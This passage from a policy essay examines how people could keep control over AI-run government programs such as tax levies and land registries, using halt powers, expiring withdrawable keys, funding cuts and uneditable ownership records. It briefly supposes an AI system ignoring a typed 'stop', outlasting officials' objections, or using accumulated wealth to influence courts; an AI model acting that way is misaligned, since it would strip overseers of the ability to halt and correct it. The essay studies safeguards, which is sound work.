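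The sharpest disagreement is over whether AI systems should own anything. Kulveit and colleagues list limits on AI ownership as a possible remedy, while Salib and Goldstein think ownership would give AI systems a reason to keep the peace. Both could be right at different times, because property may give an AI system a reason to support the courts while it is weak, and enough wealth to influence them once its share of the economy has grown.

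### A few decisive powers

Defenders of the argument from ownership can concede most of this and reply that command never consisted of checking cases. A finance minister commands the tax office without reading individual levies because she can stop a program, parliament can refuse to fund it, and a court can order the office to refund the money. Each of these powers works as easily on a million levies as on one, so the growth in cases doesn't weaken her command.

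Robodebt supports this reply, since the program kept running after Terry Carney's rulings and ended after a single concession in the Federal Court. Using such powers well would take people much less time than reviewing ten million files.

Halting a levy program is also cheap. If a tax office that borrows at 5% a year delays €200 million of collections by a week, the delay costs about €190,000, plus whatever debtors hide in the meantime. Halting a program that pays pensions would do far more harm, because people would miss their rent within days. A government could therefore keep the two kinds of program separate, so that officials could halt levies on owners without halting payments to them.

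Officials must be able to halt the levies without the program's cooperation. If an official can only type "stop" into the system itself, the system could ignore her. She has more control if banks accept levy instructions only with a digital key that people hold and can withdraw, and more still if the key expires every three months unless officials renew it. To continue the levies, an AI system would then have to get people to renew the key, instead of merely outlasting their objections. Officials might renew it without much thought, but with only four decisions a year they could spend several weeks on each, while Jonas had 72 seconds for each levy.

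Refusing funds works only on a program that needs them. Parliament can cut off a tax office's budget, but that power would have little effect on an AI-run company that earns its own revenue. Restitution requires records of who owned what before the transfers, in a copy that the program cannot edit. If a reliable copy exists, a court could order a bank to restore thousands of accounts to their state on an earlier date and hear the disputed cases afterwards. Otherwise, it might have to settle for payments by broad category, like those made to American mortgage borrowers.

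A minister who can halt all enforcement can also halt the enforcement of judgments against the government or her friends. Davidson and his co-authors raise a similar concern about small groups. This risk is a reason to divide these powers among different people and to let a court order a program to restart as well as to stop.

People also have to know when to use the decisive powers. The obvious sources of warning are objections and random audits, so those powers can't work without some review of individual cases. A regulator might learn more from three hundred complaints about the same fee than from any single one, as long as somebody reads them together. Marta also needs a reviewer because stopping the program tomorrow wouldn't return the €3,000 it took yesterday.

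Kulveit and colleagues would probably regard these powers, like mandates for human oversight, as stopgaps. They argue that the more value a restriction sacrifices, the stronger the incentive to get around it, and that countries that give up the benefits of AI may fall behind those that don't. They think such restrictions gain time and could be an important step towards something more robust.

Stopping an AI system also becomes more disruptive as people forget how to do its work. A government might keep its legal power to halt the land registry's software long after the last clerk who could record a sale by hand had retired. House sales and mortgages would then stop on the first day of any halt, and owners would be among those asking the minister to turn the software back on. Having staff run a small district's registry without the software for one week a year would preserve the skill, but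 it would delay some sales and add a few salaries that would look wasteful in any year when nothing went wrong.
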